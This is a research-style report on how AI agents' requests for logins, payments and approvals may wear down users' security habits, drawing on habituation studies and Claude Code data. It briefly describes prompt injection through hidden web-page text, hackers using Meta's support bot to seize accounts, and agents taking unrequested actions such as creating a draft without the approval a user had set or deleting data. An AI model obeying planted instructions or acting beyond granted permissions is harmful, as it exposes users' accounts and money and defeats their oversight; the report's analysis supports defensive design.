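# How consumer AI products reshape public security habits and norms

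## What AI agents ask of their users, and how that could affect everyone

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing, buying, sending or deleting. Large companies began offering the public agents that operate a web browser in 2025. By December 2026 these agents could sign in to people's accounts, work in their email and pay for things. An agent needs access to do this, and it mostly gets that access by asking the user. Some of its requests are for things people have long been advised to withhold, including passwords, one-time codes, access to accounts left open, and approval of requests they haven't read closely. One worry is that this puts users' own accounts at risk. Another is that people who get used to saying yes to an agent might respond differently when a stranger asks, and that people who have never used an agent might pick up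 the looser habits too.

Paying an electricity bill takes more of these decisions than one might expect. Suppose the user has ChatGPT's cloud browser, a web browser that runs on a remote computer and that the model operates. Going by the steps in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user has to decide:

1. Whether to let ChatGPT open the utility's website. By default it asks before each new site.
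2. Whether the sign-in request is genuine. ChatGPT shows the web address and a preview of the form, and a second model has already checked the request for signs of deception.
3. Whether to type the username and password into that form.
4. Whether to enter a two-factor code, if the utility sends one.
5. Whether to confirm the payment, which ChatGPT asks about in the chat.
6. Whether to leave the account open afterwards. The login stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data, so doing nothing means leaving it open.

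A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, a one-time code, a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces the password) or a login session. Typing the password and the code is a credential handover, in which the user gives another party a credential, or control of a logged-in session, so that it can act as the user. Leaving the session open extends the handover. The questions about opening the website and making the payment are permission prompts, which are requests for the user to allow or deny one action before it runs.

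Phishing means deceiving someone, or an agent acting for them, into giving an attacker credentials or access. A typical phishing message shows a person a login form they did not look for and gives them a reason to fill it in. ChatGPT's cloud browser also shows users login forms they did not navigate to, but for a legitimate reason. Users can still tell the two apart, because the legitimate form appears inside ChatGPT and shows the address, and OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords or codes into the conversation. But filling in the legitimate form is close to what an attacker wants users to do, which is the main reason to suspect that agents could affect phishing at all.

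An attacker can also target the agent instead of the user. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that it acts against its user. When OpenAI launched an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, it gave the example of text hidden in a web page that could trick the agent into "taking a harmful action on a site the user has logged into" (quoted in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*). OpenAI still warns cloud browser users that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk.

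OpenAI's newest consumer agents start some of these exchanges themselves. The company launched "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations, in September 2026 and opened them to its cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. A dot can pay through a feature called Wallet. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent never receives the real card number. For some US subscribers, a dot can also send text messages unprompted, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Scams also commonly begin with an unexpected text about a bill, so legitimate and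 fraudulent requests now arrive through the same channel.

### Four ways into an account

How much harm a hijacked or mistaken agent could do depends a lot on how it got in.

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to type the password into the chat. The model then reads the password, and whoever controls the agent can do anything the owner can do with it, unless the site requires a second factor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* advises against this and offers a takeover mode, in which the user takes control of the agent's browser to log in. The cloud browser's sign-in form serves the same purpose by sending what the user types straight to the remote browser, so the model sees neither username nor password. The model still gets the signed-in session, which gives it the same pages and buttons that the owner would see.

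An agent can work in a browser where the user has already signed in, so the user doesn't have to share a password and may not notice giving the agent access to anything. Agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, works this way, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents operate. The software describes the current page to the model, the model picks an action such as clicking or entering text, and the software executes it and repeats the process. A bank balance or a private message on the page can therefore reach the model. The paper reports 30 privacy vulnerabilities across the eight browser agents tested, with at least one in each. It also notes that if an agent uses its owner's main browser profile, a flaw could leak long-term browsing history or credentials.

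An open session works as a credential, though people may not think of it as one. The technology site Notebookcheck points out that with the cloud browser, a session cookie, the small file a website uses to recognize a signed-in browser, opens the account without the password or the second factor. In October 2025 the developer Simon Willison quoted advice from OpenAI's security chief to keep the agent logged out when a task needs no account, and to use logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart was an example of a safer task, and "Review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" of a riskier one.

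Password managers, programs that store a person's logins, offer a third route. In the version that 1Password built for Anthropic's Claude, the agent requests a login, the user approves or denies the request in 1Password's desktop app, and 1Password fills in the form. Claude learns whether the login worked and some details about the saved item, but never the password. Each new agent session requires a new approval. Vargas (2026) observed in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* that the protection ends after login, when the agent begins operating inside the account. Dots gained a similar feature on December 2. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The user may therefore forget having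 approved access that the dot still has.

The narrowest way to give an agent access to an account is a scoped token, a revocable key that lets software do only named things in the account, without the password. The user signs in at the service itself, and the service issues the token, usually through a standard called OAuth. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes this arrangement for connecting ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive and Outlook. Even a scoped token allows a good deal of damage if it covers reading and sending email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that choosing a stricter permission setting does not remove the access granted at the other service, which lasts until the user disconnects the account. Even so, OpenAI recommends connected apps over the cloud browser wherever an app can do the task.

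The routes also differ in the habits they encourage. Typing a password on request is practice for doing what phishing relies on. When an agent works in an already open browser, the user doesn't have to do anything visible, but may come to think of software acting inside their bank account as normal. With a password manager or a token, the user gets used to approving requests without revealing a secret. That seems healthier, although attackers can put up their own approval screens. These are guesses based on how the products are designed, as none of the companies' pages includes measurements of users' habits.

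### Three ways of handling permission

Once an agent is inside an account, the product needs a way to decide which actions may run. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), by two security researchers at the University of Washington, is the most systematic account of how products do this. The researchers surveyed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 and, in late May and early June 2026, tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and agent mode, and OpenAI's desktop agent Codex. For each agent, they set up a clean account and, where the product allowed it, limited access to something small, such as a test Gmail account or a folder. They then gave the agent tasks under every available setting and checked whether revoking access worked.

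Consumer products combine three ways of deciding whether an AI agent may take an action. The first is a permission prompt, which the user must answer before each action. The second is a set of standing rules that the user chooses in advance, for instance that the agent may read email freely but must ask before sending any. A very broad rule, such as "always allow", is a blanket permission grant, meaning that one approval covers many future actions. The third is automated review, in which a model decides on each action in place of the user.

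Four of the five agents asked users to approve individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode did this most, asking about every action that fell under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They warn, citing older research, that people who face too many prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too much. The academic proposals mostly avoid this design. Only three of the 21 have the user judge actions as they come up, while 12 try to reduce how much the user must specify, five of them by predicting the right rules from context. But only six of the 21 clearly let a user change or revoke a permission later.

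The alternatives to constant prompting gave users little control. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail freely. In Claude, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not needing approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft is minor, but a user who had picked that setting would reasonably expect a prompt before every draft. Michael and Roesner say users must choose between frequent interruptions and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control. Their study covers two companies' closed products at one point in time, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

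Some of it is also out of date. ChatGPT users can now set standing rules for connected apps, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and a prompt may include an "Always allow" button. OpenAI keeps the broadest option out of the standard account-wide menu but may offer it for individual apps. The cloud browser has also changed quickly. In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI told users that the browser accepted no credentials and completed no payments, and that a task would stop if a site required either. The browser now handles both. Unlike the agent mode Michael and Roesner tried, it also asks before visiting a new site unless the user changes the setting.

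Anthropic has moved toward automated review. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists a manual mode, an automatic mode in which Claude checks each action for safety, and a mode that skips approvals. The automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the browser side panel. Claude in Chrome could not pay the electricity bill in any mode, because Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases. In Claude Code, a tool mainly for programmers, automated review is now the default for interactive sessions. A separate model blocks risky actions, and the software goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. How often these reviewers catch bad actions is very important, but it is a separate question from how they affect users' habits.

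If the danger lies in clicking "Allow" hundreds of times, it applies more to the products of early June 2026 than to those of December. Users now make fewer decisions, but some are much larger, such as choosing a mode, saving a login or clicking "always allow". It's not obvious which pattern loosens a person's habits more.

### From one user's habits to other people's losses

Agents still have far fewer users than chatbots. About 8% of US adults use agentic AI, according to a survey of 7,675 people covered in Rijo's *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (2026). TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% use chatbots. The 8% figure is probably low by now, because it dates from September, before OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers. General AI use has been climbing fast. The share of adults who use AI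 at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

Most people do not use an agent, so any effect on them has to be indirect, such as through norms. A security behavior is something a person does, such as checking the address before typing a password. A security norm is a shared belief about what people do, or ought to do, to stay secure, such as the belief that no honest company asks for your password. Behavior and norms do not always match. A user may give an agent a login while still thinking it unwise. Someone who has never used an agent may hear colleagues talk about giving theirs an airline login, and stop finding requests for logins strange.

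The other way doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. Suppose an attacker gets into a woman's messaging account because she approved a login without reading the prompt. The attacker writes to her contacts, says she has lost her phone and wallet, and asks for money. The contacts see a familiar name above years of real messages, and one of them pays. That person has lost money because of her lapse, while she may have lost only a few hours. Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. She had little reason to consider her contacts' savings when deciding how carefully to read the prompt, and the deployer, the company that offers the agent and sets its defaults, may have little reason to consider them either.

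Michael and Roesner cite a June 2026 report by the journalist Brian Krebs that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. Because the bot belonged to Meta, account owners could become victims without using an AI agent themselves.

Put together, the worry about the public at large is a causal chain:

1. A person uses an agent.
2. The person's response to the agent's requests changes. They may, for example, start approving prompts without reading them. Psychologists call a weaker response to a repeated stimulus habituation.
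3. The change carries over to requests from elsewhere, such as a text that appears to come from a bank.
4. It spreads to other people, including people who use no agent, as they see what others do and revise their idea of what is normal.
5. More people lose accounts or money to phishing.

The chain can break at any link. People might click through an agent's prompts but stay as wary as ever of texts from a bank, or users' habits might loosen without anyone around them noticing. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. Some harm can happen even if the chain breaks. A user who stops reading prompts is exposed to prompt injection right away, and one hijacked account can hurt the owner's contacts even if norms don't change.

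The size of the effect depends mostly on how far it spreads beyond people who use agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that using an agent made a person 25% more likely to fall for a phishing message. With 8% of adults using agents, and assuming they were initially as vulnerable as everyone else, the national rate would rise by only 2% if non-users were unaffected. A much smaller shift in what everyone considers normal could do more damage.

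The way AI agents ask for access could also improve security for users and the people they know. The cloud browser has a model check a sign-in request for deception before the user sees it, which few people do reliably themselves. Someone who has spent a year approving logins through a password manager, without typing a password, might find it odd when a web page asks for one, and might mention this to a relative who was about to fill in the form.

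## Why people stop reading approval prompts and grant blanket permission

An agent that often asks for permission gives its user a lot of practice at saying yes. Older software did the same, and researchers have measured the effects for years, mostly with browser warnings and phone permissions. The data on agents are newer and come mainly from programmers. There are two main explanations for why people don't read prompts. One is habituation, in which people stop paying attention without deciding to. The other is that reading a prompt often takes more effort than it's worth, so skipping it is fairly sensible. The difference matters because a more noticeable prompt could counter habituation but would do little for someone who has correctly concluded that reading isn't worth the time.

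### How habituation works

Habituation is a form of learning, so it differs from simply getting tired. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain it with a theory from 1970, in which the brain keeps a model of what it has already seen. Applied to a permission prompt, the theory goes roughly like this:

1. A person sees the prompt for the first time, pays attention, and forms a mental model of it.
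2. When a similar prompt appears, the brain compares it with the model automatically and unconsciously.
3. If the two match, the brain dampens its response, and the person relies on the memory more than on the screen.
4. Each repetition makes the model more stable and the response weaker.
5. If the prompt looks different enough, attention returns. Psychologists call this sensitization.
6. If the prompt stays away for a while, the model fades and the response partly recovers.

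A dangerous request can look almost exactly like a harmless one. An agent's requests to read a calendar and to email that calendar to a stranger might appear in the same box with the same buttons and differ in one line of text. Someone who already recognizes the box may never read that line.

### Testing habituation over days and weeks

Most earlier studies of habituation to warnings packed many warnings into a single session. Vance and colleagues followed people for longer, in two experiments.

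In the first, 15 people aged 19 to 29 spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner on five consecutive days, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they viewed 260 images for three seconds each. They included 20 security warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed between showings by gaining a symbol or red background, jiggling, or zooming. Each warning appeared four times a day. The other images showed ordinary software, and some were new every day, which let the researchers separate habituation from fatigue.

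Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as the same warnings were repeated within a day, and activity in another region, the insula, fell from day to day. People's gaze also settled on fewer points per image, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Brain activity and the number of gaze points both fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

A night away from the warnings restored some attention, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. The scans showed significant recovery in nearly every relevant brain area on days two to four, and none on day five. The eye-tracking data suggested that recovery may shrink with repeated exposure. The researchers tested the scan data for the same trend and found no clear evidence of it, though fifteen people is a small sample for detecting one.

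Someone who glances at a warning might still recognize it and do the safe thing, so the second experiment measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store. The researchers had built the store but told the students that someone else ran it. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were instructed never to install an app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on this list, and they knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

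At the start, students refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the refusal rate had dropped to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and to 76% among those whose warning kept changing its appearance. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) had already found in *From Warning to Wallpaper* that changing warnings slowed habituation, using brain scans of 25 people and the mouse movements of 80, but they did not follow people over weeks.

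In the study's statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusing by a little under 3% for students who saw the fixed design. About 70 warnings, at fewer than five a day, were enough to reduce the students' refusal rate from nearly nine in ten to a little over half. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, although this estimate is imprecise. Varying the design slowed the decline but did not increase the recovery after a break.

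None of the forbidden apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. But the apps were harmless for both groups, and only the appearance of the warnings differed. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end therefore probably reflects habituation, while the 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings could come from either habituation or the crying wolf effect.

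A person whose consumer agent pays bills and books appointments might see a handful of prompts a day, which is much closer to the number of warnings these students saw than to the number a programmer sees. If the result carries over to agents, a few weeks of ordinary use could be enough to produce the same effect.

### What browsers and phones showed

Repetition is only part of the explanation, because people respond very differently to different warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from people who had agreed to share browser statistics to see what happened after more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some of these flagged phishing sites, and others flagged sites that could infect a computer with malware. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity, which might mean that someone was intercepting the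 connection but often meant only that the site's owner had made a mistake. The share of warnings that users clicked through was as follows:

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Small laboratory experiments had given many security experts the impression that users ignore practically all security warnings. Akhawe and Felt then showed that people mostly obeyed five of the six warnings they studied. People obeyed the malware and phishing warnings most, and the list behind those warnings had a negligible rate of false alarms.

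Chrome's certificate warning was the exception, partly because of how each browser handled repeat visits. If a Firefox user decided to trust a site despite the warning, Firefox saved the decision by default and did not warn them again about the same certificate. Chrome warned them every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. This user clicks through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox but nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, despite making the same choices. Any comparison of approval rates between AI agents has the same problem, because a product that asks repeatedly about something the user has already accepted will have a higher rate.

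Repeated prompts may also wear people down. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of certificate error 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were less common, the rate was 57.4%, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. They also suggest that expired-certificate warnings are more surprising because they often appear on sites that used to work. That would also fit habituation theory, since surprise brings attention back.

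Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspect that skilled users feel more confident, so data on how programmers use agents may not apply to other people.

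Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with simpler text, a bright blue button for the safe choice, and a link for continuing that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced" (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). The share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62% when the new version came out in August 2014, and it was still 61% several months later. In an earlier controlled test, the new text alone raised the share only from 30.9% to 32.1%, while the new text and design together raised it to 58.3%.

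But people did not understand the new warning much better. On a two-choice survey question about what the danger was, 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% for the old text but no better than guessing. So a company can get many more people to do the safe thing without getting them to understand why. This works well when one choice is nearly always safer, as with leaving a suspicious site. An agent's permission prompt is harder to design this way because the user usually wants the action, and a prompt that steered everyone toward "Deny" would make the agent useless.

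The improvement also lasted, unlike the students' caution in Vance and colleagues' field experiment. One likely reason is that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so their attention had plenty of time to recover between warnings.

Android originally listed an app's permissions before installation, as the students' app store did. Felt and other colleagues studied those screens in 2012, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes such research as finding that users' attention and comprehension were limited. Android later moved toward asking when an app first needs access to something, such as the microphone. This gives the user some context, since they may have just pressed a record button, but it replaces one list with several interruptions during use. AI agents can interrupt even more often, because they may ask about each action they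 take, whereas a phone app typically asks once for each kind of access.

### How Claude Code's users respond to prompts

The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reported 97%.

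When Claude asks users to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinize plans and click through prompts reflexively. That may be right, but a programmer can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, which has little to do with looking for danger.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment, which is much better evidence than the approval rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

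Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Automated review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that automated review had allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline within a session looks like habituation, though it would be far faster than the students'. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, rather than becoming habituated.

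The low starting point is harder to explain. About five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in the session, when they had barely had time to get used to the study's own prompts. Some may have brought the habit from their everyday work, some may not have understood the command, and others may have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. That last explanation has some precedent. In a laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

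An older result suggests that people can miss a change even without these complications. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. That figure is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, surely by coincidence, since the tasks were quite different, but in both cases people saw a familiar box with new contents.

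The students in the app store did much better than the testers, still refusing 55% of forbidden apps after about 70 warnings. They had a short list of things to look for and a reason to care, and more than a third of their warnings contained something on the list. The testers had one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, and nobody had told them to look for it. Real users of agents are more like the testers in this respect, but they have their own files and money at stake.

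Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live system, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. This suggests that manual approval performs poorly outside the laboratory too. But users chose their own settings, and those who approve manually may do different and riskier work.

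This evidence all concerns coding, and Anthropic published it to justify a change to its own product. It's not obvious whether ordinary consumers would do better or worse than programmers. "Send $400 to this account" is easier to judge than a line of code, but consumers may know less about what can go wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides some evidence from everyday tasks. Salerno and colleagues had 113 people supervise an assistant handling email and travel, and report that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

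### Approving nearly everything can be sensible

By itself, the 97% approval rate is very weak evidence of whether people are paying attention. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user who refuses only dangerous actions will approve 99.9% of prompts. Claude Code's users refuse more often than that, presumably because they sometimes dislike an action for reasons other than danger. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, researchers have to plant something that a reader would refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment, or look for other signs of effort.

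In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers for about seven months as they reviewed code written by AI agents, looking for signs of effort. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The rise in approval of agent-written code also tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the idea that reviewers were simply responding to better agents.

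Yu and colleagues argue that habituation fits this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. This reasoning seems wrong, because reviewers with good reason to expect fewer mistakes also have good reason to inspect less closely, and they have less to comment on when the code is cleaner. Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the code improved, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if it did.

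Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that ignoring security advice can be rational, because everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of people a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth only about one second of each person's time a day. Herley estimated that phishing cost US internet users about 33 cents each per year in direct losses, so advice on spotting it was worth at most 2.6 minutes of a user's time a year, valued at the minimum wage. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm.

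Those estimates are old, but the method still applies. Reading a permission prompt pays off for the user only if

p × g × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, g is how much reading raises the chance of catching it, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is the cost of the time. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, that reading raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points, and that the loss would be $500. Reading is then worth 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $500, or 2.5 cents. If it takes ten seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about 5.6 cents. On these numbers the user should not read the prompt.

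The numbers are invented, and fairly small changes would reverse the answer. Reading would be worthwhile if it took less than about 4.5 seconds, if more than one action in 4,500 were dangerous, or if the loss were above about $1,100. If an agent is about to move $5,000, the benefit of reading is 25 cents, so reading is clearly worthwhile. Losses to other people matter too. If a hijacked account would also cost the owner's contacts a total of $1,000, the combined benefit of reading is 7.5 cents, which makes it worthwhile for society but still not for the user.

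The sensible approach, then, is to glance at most prompts and slow down when something looks important or odd, and many programmers report doing this. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Asked more generally, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

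The two explanations can combine. Someone can reasonably decide to stop reading every prompt in full, expecting to notice anything alarming at a glance. Habituation then weakens their ability to do so, which they didn't choose and may not be aware of. Anthropic's testers only had to notice a clearly dangerous command, and most did not stop it. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to habituation, because the testers had nothing at stake and so had little reason to look. But nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents believe they read carefully, and it would be surprising if that many could pass such a test.

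### From single approvals to blanket grants

Once a person has mostly stopped reading prompts, clicking through them takes time and has little benefit. Granting blanket permission saves that time. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The programmer sometimes bypassed permissions altogether.

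The same invented numbers illustrate how strong the temptation to stop reading can be. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day, one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous action causes a $500 loss. Without any checking, the expected loss is $5 a day. Suppose also that clicking through without really reading takes two seconds per prompt and catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as it did for Anthropic's testers. For simplicity, assume careful reading catches half.

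| What the user does | Cost of time per day | Loss prevented per day | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt for ten seconds | $5.56 | $2.50 | –$3.06 |
| Clicks through in two seconds | $1.11 | $0.68 | –$0.43 |
| Grants blanket permission | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Granting blanket permission is the best option, even though it prevents no dangerous actions. Clicking through the prompts is even less worthwhile for someone who catches only 5% of dangerous actions, as the testers did late in their sessions, because it would save 25 cents a day and still take $1.11 of time.

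According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. An allow-rule lets a type of command run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as letting the agent run any Python program. The share with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode.

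In some ways, these figures are better evidence of how people feel about prompts than the approval rate. A person can approve 97% of prompts because 97% of the actions are fine, but someone who turns prompts off has decided that catching the other few percent isn't worth the interruptions. That might still be reasonable, since some users run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82.2% said they grant permission more readily in a controlled environment.

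*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes largely to the alternative of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show only a short command to run a script, when the danger was in the script's contents. Such a prompt makes g in the inequality close to zero, so it isn't worth any time to read. We can't tell from these reports how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble.

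The calculation in the table also leaves out an important risk of blanket grants, which is that the actions may change after the prompts stop. A user decides on a grant by looking at the action in front of them, but the grant may cover actions they have never seen. Someone tired of approving a harmless Python script might allow all Python programs, including one that deletes their files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "always allow" options as reducing fatigue while silently widening what the user trusts. Firefox's remembered exceptions were much narrower, each covering one certificate on one site, yet users unticked the box for remembering them about a fifth of the time. Some programmers are similarly cautious with agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% preferred to decide each time rather than grant blanket permission.

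Consumers should feel less of this pressure because they get fewer prompts. Five prompts a day at two seconds each cost under six cents of a person's time, which gives them little reason to search the settings. But if the prompt has an "Always allow" button, granting blanket permission takes no more effort than approving once, so even mild annoyance might be enough to make someone choose it.

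## Whether habits learned with one prompt carry over to others

If people who approve an agent's requests without reading them stay as careful as ever everywhere else, the damage is mostly limited to the accounts the agent can reach. Agents can affect how someone answers a text that seems to come from their bank only if a habit learned with one kind of request carries over and changes the response to another kind. Psychologists call the kind of carry-over studied here generalization of habituation, in which someone who has habituated to one thing also pays less attention to something new that resembles it.

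Carry-over is easy to confuse with tiredness or a change of mind. Someone worn out from answering prompts all afternoon should respond carelessly to everything, including things that look nothing like a prompt. Someone who has seen a month of harmless requests from an agent might conclude that requests for access are usually fine, but they could explain that belief to a friend and might drop it after reading about a scam. Habituation is unconscious, so someone could sincerely believe that they treat their bank's messages with great care while paying less attention to them than they did a year ago.

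### Fourteen score boxes and a warning

In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested for carry-over in an online experiment with 600 Americans. They paid each person $1.50 to spend about five minutes sorting pictures of Batman on web pages into photographs and cartoons. Participants had ten seconds per picture and believed that each mistake would cost them five cents of their bonus and that the pages were live websites that could harm their computers. In fact, the pages in the main task were screenshots, and everyone got the full bonus.

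After each picture, a small box showed the participant's score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The researchers modeled this box on the one Firefox shows when a website asks for the user's location. Each participant eventually saw a different message instead, and the task ended. About half saw it after their first picture, before any score box had appeared. The others saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 score boxes. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so any difference in how they responded to the message should come from the additional pictures and score boxes the second group saw.

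Each participant saw one of five messages, with about 60 people in each of the ten resulting groups:

- a request to share the user's location, which looked the most like the score box
- a request to install a browser extension, which looked the next most like it
- a message asking whether to save a program file, which looked quite different
- a message asking whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that attackers often use to spread malware, which also looked quite different
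- a picture of a yellow duck

Vance and colleagues report their results as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When the location request came first, the odds of clicking through it were 0.33, which is a probability of 0.33/1.33, or about 25%. After 14 score boxes the odds were 2.60 times as high, or 0.86, which is a probability of about 46%. The other results convert in the same way:

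| Message | Clicked through when shown first | Clicked through after 14 score boxes | Odds ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) |
| Extension request | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) |
| Save program file | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) |

A minute or two of dismissing harmless boxes nearly doubled the proportion of people who agreed to share their location with an unknown website. That's a large effect for so little practice, but the confidence interval is wide, and the true effect could be quite small. The result for the extension request is weaker. It is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for an increase but not a decrease, and its confidence interval includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

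### How much similarity mattered

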